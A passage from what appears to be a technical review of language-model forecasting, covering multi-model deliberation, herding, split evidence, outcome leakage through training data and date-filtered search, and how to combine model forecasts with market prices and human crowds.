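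Murphy tried the method on ForecastBench and found it worse than the plain mean. In that version, the reviewing model received the reasoning but not the probabilities, and could run its own searches. The test was preliminary and Murphy gives no figures, so the difference in results is hard to explain. If Murphy's reviewer replaced the mean every time, the lack of a fallback to the mean could be one reason.

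### Discussion among different models and among copies

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions. Each model first forecast alone, then read the other two forecasts with their reasoning and could revise its own. The group's forecast was the median. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others consisted of three copies of one of these models. The researchers also varied whether all three models received the same background information or each received a different part of it.

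| Group | Information | Brier score before | Brier score after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Three different models | Different | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Three copies | Same | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Three copies | Different | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.90 |

Discussion helped the mixed groups but not the copies. The one significant result would just miss the usual threshold after correcting for four tests. The contrast between the two kinds of group is better supported. With the same information, their changes differ by 0.016, which is nearly three standard errors if the errors in the two changes are independent.

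It is less clear that variety itself was the cause. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that the study didn't measure whether the different models made different errors. Nearly all the harm in the groups of copies came from Gemini, whose log score worsened by about 0.05 in both conditions, while the changes for GPT-5 and Claude were below 0.02. Gemini also had the worst scores before discussion, though on a different third of the questions. The mixed groups may therefore have gained partly because their weakest member read two better forecasts.

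Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, instead had three small models from different companies chat until they agreed, in messages averaging seven words. The models forecast 44 outcomes at the 2026 soccer World Cup without a search tool. On 31 of the 44, averaging the groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than averaging the models' independent ones. Copies of one model gained nothing from chatting, but the researchers tested this only on estimating the number of disks in a jar and on reviewing conference papers.

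Discussion may have improved the World Cup scores partly by just making the models more confident. The researchers scored the probability that each source gave to the betting market's favorite, and favorites won 35 times. If the models were too cautious about favorites at first, a discussion that only made them more confident would have improved their scores. Platt scaling can do the same without discussion. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was also more accurate on its own than the discussion groups. It would have been hard to take advantage of this, because the same model did worst of the three when the researchers had them look for sabotage by an AI agent.

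### Giving each agent different evidence

If copies of a model have no new information to exchange, a developer can give them different evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, took up to 20 documents per question and gave the most relevant half to all three agents. They distributed the rest among the agents in turn, so each also had a few documents that the others lacked. The agents wrote forecasts and arguments, but shared only the arguments and the documents cited in them. They then forecast again, and the system averaged the results.

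All three agents used GPT-5.4-mini. The table gives Brier scores, before any correction for overconfidence, on 250 Polymarket questions and 231 questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark.

| Evidence | What agents exchange | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same for all | Arguments | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Split | Arguments | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
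| Split | Probabilities | 0.1687 | – |
| Split | Nothing | 0.1698 | – |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that splitting the evidence is the main source of the improvement holds only for FutureX, where the split accounted for the improvement and hiding the probabilities did almost nothing. On the Polymarket questions, hiding the probabilities achieved nearly all of the improvement, and splitting the evidence as well improved the score by just 0.0002. The main ablation (a test with one component removed) doesn't show this difference because it both gave all the models the same evidence and revealed the probabilities.

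The experiment also shows herding directly. When agents with the same evidence saw each other's probabilities, their disagreement fell by about three-quarters after one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. The probabilities stayed further apart when the evidence was split among the agents.

With split evidence, exchanging arguments improved the score by only 0.005 compared with averaging the first forecasts, which was not a significant difference. This is consistent with Schneider and Schramm's finding that discussion helped mixed groups about as much when they had the same information as when they had different information. But the background information in their study hardly improved the forecasts, so sharing it could not have helped much.

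Li and colleagues also ran the method from *AIA Forecaster* on their fixed sets of documents, where the supervisor had no new evidence to find. The method scored 0.190 and 0.276, worse than the ordinary debate in the table's first row. A forecaster who knew each benchmark's base rate and always gave it would have scored 0.178 on the Polymarket questions and 0.229 on FutureX. Only the split-evidence system did better than this on both.

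Li and colleagues moved forecasts above 30% halfway back toward 30%, and lower forecasts a fifth of the way, which improved the scores further, to 0.158 and 0.201. The theory of extremizing suggests the opposite adjustment, moving the average away from the prior, when agents have different evidence. The agents' overconfidence evidently outweighed the effect of their separate evidence, some of which they had already shared before the adjustment.

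### What copies of a model can tell each other

Members of a human team can know things their teammates don't, for example from working in a central bank or reading Italian newspapers. Copies of one model have no such private knowledge, and different models have only a little. Li and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, under certain assumptions, debate among agents with the same evidence does not change their expected accuracy.

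Copies can still help each other if they find different things when they search, as in the WorldAtlas case. They can also catch each other's mistakes. One copy may overlook a deadline in the question's criteria or take last year's figure for this year's, and another can point this out even if both have the same information. The theoretical limit doesn't rule this out, because a model rarely makes full use of the text it is given. But the copies won't catch the mistake if they all misread the question the same way.

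This suggests focusing effort on disagreements that someone can check. If two draws give different dates for a court hearing, a search can find the correct date. If they agree on the facts but give probabilities of 60% and 75%, more discussion may only produce a compromise, which averaging can produce with less computation.

### Deferring to the most confident

A discussion can also spread one participant's overconfidence. Suppose three models forecast 60%, 65% and 95%, and the first two move halfway toward the third because its arguments are worded confidently. The average rises from 73% to 84%, and the forecasts end up closer together. If the third model had no better evidence, no new information supports the rise. The change improves the expected Brier score, by the break-even rule for corrections, only if such events happen more than about 79% of the time.

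People are susceptible to this. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* (2021) cites earlier evidence that seeing how confident others are can lead people to change their predictions for the worse. Models may be more susceptible. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large groups of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, early leads grew far more than they generally do among people, and the agents were less able to correct them. However, choosing songs is a matter of taste, and the agents saw only counts, with no arguments to evaluate.

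Hiding the probabilities, as Li and colleagues did, removes one signal of confidence, but an argument can still be worded confidently. Keeping the mean forecast unless a supervisor is highly confident also limits the damage, but it relies on the supervisor's confidence rating, and models are often overconfident in their answers.

A direct test would change only the tone and stated probability of one agent's argument, from a hesitant 60% to an emphatic 95%. If the other agents are weighing the evidence, their forecasts should move by about the same amount with either version. A third version could keep the hesitant tone but add an article with decisive evidence, to check that the agents move when they have good reason to.

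## Human forecasts and known outcomes in what a model has read

The organizer of a human panel can ask about events that haven't happened yet and keep the panelists from seeing each other's forecasts. With a language model, both precautions can fail. The model may have read how the question turned out, in its training text or in a search result. It may also have read people's forecasts, for example as a market price.

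### Outcomes in the training text

Researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved, because new ones take weeks or months to resolve. Douven found that this can badly distort comparisons. Ten of the fifteen models in that study were large commercial ones, and five were small enough to run locally. The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast.

| Questions | Small models | Large models | Gap |
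|---|---|---|---|
| Original set of 208 | 0.345 | 0.254 | 35.8% |
| 94 that resolved after every model's cutoff | 0.340 | 0.312 | 8.9% |

The small models did about equally well on both sets, so the later questions were not simply harder. The large models did worse on the later questions. Most of them have later cutoffs, so they had more chances to read the outcomes of the older questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and for 44% of the others.

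This doesn't show that large models are hardly better at forecasting, because a better forecaster had little information to work with. The models had no search tool, and on the 94 later questions both groups did worse than always answering 50%. A later cutoff also provides more recent background, which helps even if the outcome isn't in the training text.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, and people struggle to ignore what they know too. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how obscure historical conflicts had ended and asked them to estimate the probability of each possible outcome as if they hadn't been told. They still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than people who hadn't been told.

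In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models answered 201 Metaculus questions that had resolved before all their cutoffs and 276 that resolved after them. The instruction removed 48% of their advantage on the older questions. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger advantage than the others (0.097 against 0.067 in Brier score), although only about 1% of their written reasoning referred to anything after the permitted date. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for contamination.

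The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions, from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions that neither could have seen. Knowledge of recent background may explain some of this gap, but the instruction also ruled out using that.

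### Outcomes in search results

A question from after the cutoff is a fair test only if the search tool hides pages from after the forecast date. Many developers rely on a search engine's date filter for this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with Google's filter set to the day the question opened. A third of the pages contained information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly hinted at the outcome or revealed it, and for 41%, at least one page revealed it. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

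The filters fail mainly because pages change after they first appear. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a 2016 article. Its text contained no later news, but a box of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran, the search returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's price histories, which keep the same address and indexed date while new prices appear in the table.

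Search rankings can leak later information even when the pages themselves haven't changed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows the results of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. Articles about conflict in the Middle East were prominent, although the date became associated with the Israel–Hamas war only in 2023.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by having gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which the search had returned the answer. It scored 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that gave strong hints or the answer. This difference is close to a worst case, because a real search would mix the few revealing pages with dozens of clean ones.

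*AIA Forecaster* estimates that 1.65% of its own search results leaked later information. Leaving out the forecasts that a checking model had flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, but the checking model had missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in a sample reviewed by hand. Leaks were much more common when gpt-oss-120b ran the searches than with the other models. 17% of its searches leaked, which affected 57% of the benchmark. Its score of 0.108 was better than that of any other model tested, so a developer who hadn't checked for leaks would have picked it as the best forecaster.

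Live questions avoid these problems, and frozen copies of the web avoid most of them. *Agentic Time Machine* instead has a model with access to the answer inspect each search result and remove leaks. Such a filter could also remove legitimate early evidence that pointed to the right answer, which would make the forecaster look worse than it is. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses simulated worlds, whose futures no model can have read about. The simulator can also estimate each event's true probability, so the score need not depend on the luck of a single outcome. But questions about simulated worlds can't test how well a model finds and judges real news.

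### How contamination misleads a fitted correction

Contamination also causes errors when a developer fits a correction or a set of weights to past questions and applies it to new ones. Suppose a model is overconfident, and events it forecasts at 80% on new questions happen 70% of the time. The developer has a record of 100 past forecasts of 80%. For 50 of them, the training data contained a trace of the outcome, and all 50 events happened. Of the other 50 events, 35 happened. The record therefore shows that 85% of the events happened, so a correction fitted to it would raise the model's 80% forecasts when they should be lowered.

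In the record, 85 of the 100 events happened, so the model looks too cautious. A correction fitted to this record would raise its 80% forecasts to 85%, when it should lower them to 70%. This worsens the expected Brier score on new questions by 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125.

Weights can be wrong in the same way. Suppose two unbiased models each have a Brier score of 0.20 on new questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Model B has a later cutoff, and its training data include the outcomes of half the questions in the record.

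| Forecast | Score on the record | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Model B | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Plain mean | 0.115 | 0.180 |
| Fitted weights (14% A, 86% B) | 0.097 | 0.190 |

The fitted weights score best on past questions but lose half the benefit of averaging on new ones. Douven's learned weights may have the same problem, because they were fitted to 160 questions whose outcomes some models could have read and others couldn't. Douven treats this as a disadvantage for the weights, which still beat the plain mean on clean questions. But the size and sign of each model's weight may partly reflect which models had seen the outcomes. A developer can avoid the problem by fitting only to questions that resolved after the latest training cutoff among the models.

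### Market prices in the prompt

Using a market price is legitimate because the price already exists when the model makes its forecast, but it makes it harder to tell how much the model contributes. *AIA Forecaster* reports a test on 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction platforms, in which the system had no access to the main betting sites and received the price only if the developers supplied it.

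| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. The model's adjustments to the price made the forecast less accurate when the model couldn't search. With search, the model scored better than the price even without seeing it. Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so these scores don't show what the developers conclude, that having the price greatly reduces the benefit of search. The price and the search results apparently supplied mostly different information, though 76 questions are too few to be sure.

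ForecastBench has run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that their median Brier Index was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. These figures correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.24, 0.10 and 0.085.

### Whether entrants do worse than the price they saw

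Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, claims more broadly that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did significantly worse on market questions than the market price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. This can be true even if the Forecasting Research Institute is right that the best systems match superforecasters, since they could do so without either group beating the market.

However, the numbers 442 and zero come from a comparison with a different price. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, but scores them against the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the older price scored 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Dominus explains this difference in the body of the analysis but leaves it out of the opening and closing statements.

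It is also unclear whether all 527 forecasters were given a price. ForecastBench runs some of its models without one, and outside teams don't publish their prompts.

In a separate count, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than the estimated score for copying the older price. Dominus doesn't test whether the individual differences are significant, and the data go back to 2024, so the count is weak evidence about the best current systems. Still, the count and the baseline models' results together support the weaker conclusion that most entrants could probably have done at least as well by submitting the price they saw.

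The claim that nobody beat the price is less secure. Cassi AI's system beat the newer price by 0.022 and the superforecasters' median beat it by 0.017, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before correcting for the 527 forecasters tested. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because others had already singled them out. But the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high score on largely the same questions, so its p-value is too low. The older price, however, was easier to beat by about 0.008 on average. A fair test would compare each forecaster with the price it saw, question by question.

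### Copying and shared closeness to the truth

Models' forecasts are often very close to market prices. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) describes four agents with web search whose forecasts for 104 matches had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. The paper concludes that the agents were essentially restating the same market price. That is plausible, since betting odds are easy to find online, but the correlation doesn't prove it. Forecasters who know which teams are strong will mostly agree without seeing each other's numbers.

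More accurate models will also tend to agree more with human forecasts even if they copy nothing. Suppose a market's forecasts typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points, a model's miss it by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The model and the market will then typically differ by about 22 points. A better model that misses by only 10 points, again with unrelated errors, will differ from the market by about 14. So if more accurate models agree more with human crowds, the reason could simply be that these models are closer to the truth.

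On ForecastBench, half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster will be close to the price. Superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

*AIA Forecaster* reports a more informative test on 1,750 open markets, again with the main betting sites blocked. Search reduced the mean squared difference between the system's forecasts and the market prices from 0.091 to 0.052, which means the typical gap fell from about 30 percentage points to 23. Some news articles may have quoted the odds, but the simplest explanation is that the system found much of the same news as the traders.

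Once the questions resolve, researchers can test whether a model's forecasts are close to the price because the model copied it or because both are accurate. Let D be the mean squared difference between the model's forecasts and the price, and let S be the model's Brier score minus the price's. If the model copies the price and adds random changes, only those changes add error, so S equals D. If the model has independent information, its departures from the price are partly corrections, so S is smaller than D. A correlation of 0.99 between the forecasts and the price shows that D is small, but S can't be inferred from it.

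Spiro looked for the reverse, people copying models, on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT was released. The community's forecasts later moved toward what models would have forecast (a correlation of 0.20). Once Spiro accounted for the actual outcomes, the models' forecasts had no detectable effect. People and models had apparently both moved toward the truth, though the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated.

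### Shared biases by topic

Models could also inherit human biases from what people have written. Spiro's evidence is the correlation of 0.87, mentioned earlier, between models' and people's average errors by topic before ChatGPT's release. The correlation rests on little data, as shown in the table, which gives the average errors in percentage points (positive if forecasts were too high) and the number of questions in brackets.

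| Topic | Models | People before ChatGPT | People after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 (16) | −8.1 (8) |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 (31) | +2.7 (15) |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 (34) | +16.8 (6) |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 (20) | +1.7 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 (90) | −6.5 (19) |

Much of the correlation comes from technology, which had 16 questions in the earlier period. Without that topic, the correlation is 0.55, based on only four data points. Shared luck in the outcomes can also inflate this correlation, as it does the correlations between models. With 16 questions, luck would typically shift both averages by about 8 points in the same direction.

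Even with five topics, the correlation was not quite significant (p = 0.053). Spiro's conclusion that models inherited these biases is a reasonable hypothesis, but the data would look much the same if some topics had simply had surprising outcomes. A better test would need hundreds of questions per topic and compare both groups with a reference forecast instead of the outcomes.

### When to average a human and a machine forecast

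A model can be less accurate than a market and still improve on it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive how much weight it should get. In terms of D and S, their result is

best weight on the model = 1/2 − S/(2D),

and the mixture's Brier score is better than the market's by D times the square of that weight. If S equals D, as for a model that only adds noise to the price, the weight is zero. A plain average beats the better of the two forecasts only if D is more than twice the difference between their Brier scores.

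Three tests fitted the weights to data:

| Test | Model | Market or crowd | Weight on the model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting* | 0.179 | 0.149 | 20% | 0.146 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 33% | 0.106 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, ForecastBench markets | 0.075 | 0.097 | 87% | 0.079 |

The liquid markets are the most useful case, because the market was the stronger forecaster and adding the model's forecast still improved on the market alone. A weight of one third implies a D of about 0.045, so the two forecasts typically differed by 21 percentage points. A plain average would then have scored about 0.107, almost as good as the fitted weights. The best weight is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%. That interval may be too narrow, because the 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates.

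The same calculation for the older system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* gives a score of about 0.15 for a plain average of the model's and the crowd's forecasts, which is no better than the crowd alone. The model was too much less accurate than the crowd for equal weighting to help.

The ForecastBench score of 0.075 matches the version of the system that had already seen the price, so most of the price's information was probably in the forecasts before the weights were fitted. That could explain why the developers conclude that the price added nothing to their system's forecasts.

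Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on 4,974 questions with four open-weight models that had no search tool. The outside forecasts came from markets, crowds and statistical models. The method blends weights fitted to each source with weights fitted to all sources, and the two sets count equally once a source has 50 resolved questions. The best single model scored 0.095, 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecasts at 0.076, but the combination improved on those forecasts by 3.35%. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement was similar but no longer statistically significant.

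Among market and crowd questions, the models' total weight averaged 20% in the quarter with the fewest participants and 3% in the quarter with the most. This makes sense if large crowds have already used most of what a model learned in training. The 33% weight in *AIA Forecaster* suggests that models with good search may deserve more weight in busy markets.

A developer can also combine human and model forecasts by showing the model the human forecast. In the test by Schoenegger and colleagues described earlier, this made the models 17% to 28% more accurate, but simply averaging the two forecasts was more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues found that models contributed about half as much to the combination if they had seen the outside forecast first. When a model shifts its forecast toward the one it was shown, the forecast loses some of the model's own information, and later averaging cannot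 restore it.

Showing people a machine's forecast has worked better. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), the combined forecasts of people who could see machine forecasts had Brier scores 6% better than those of people who couldn't. Adding the machine forecasts only at the averaging stage improved scores by 2% to 3%. The people may have been good at judging when a machine forecast left something out. A strong model with search might do this too, and *AIA Forecaster* did improve when it was given the price. Developers can test this by recording the model's forecast before and after revealing the price, then comparing the second forecast with an average of the first and the price.
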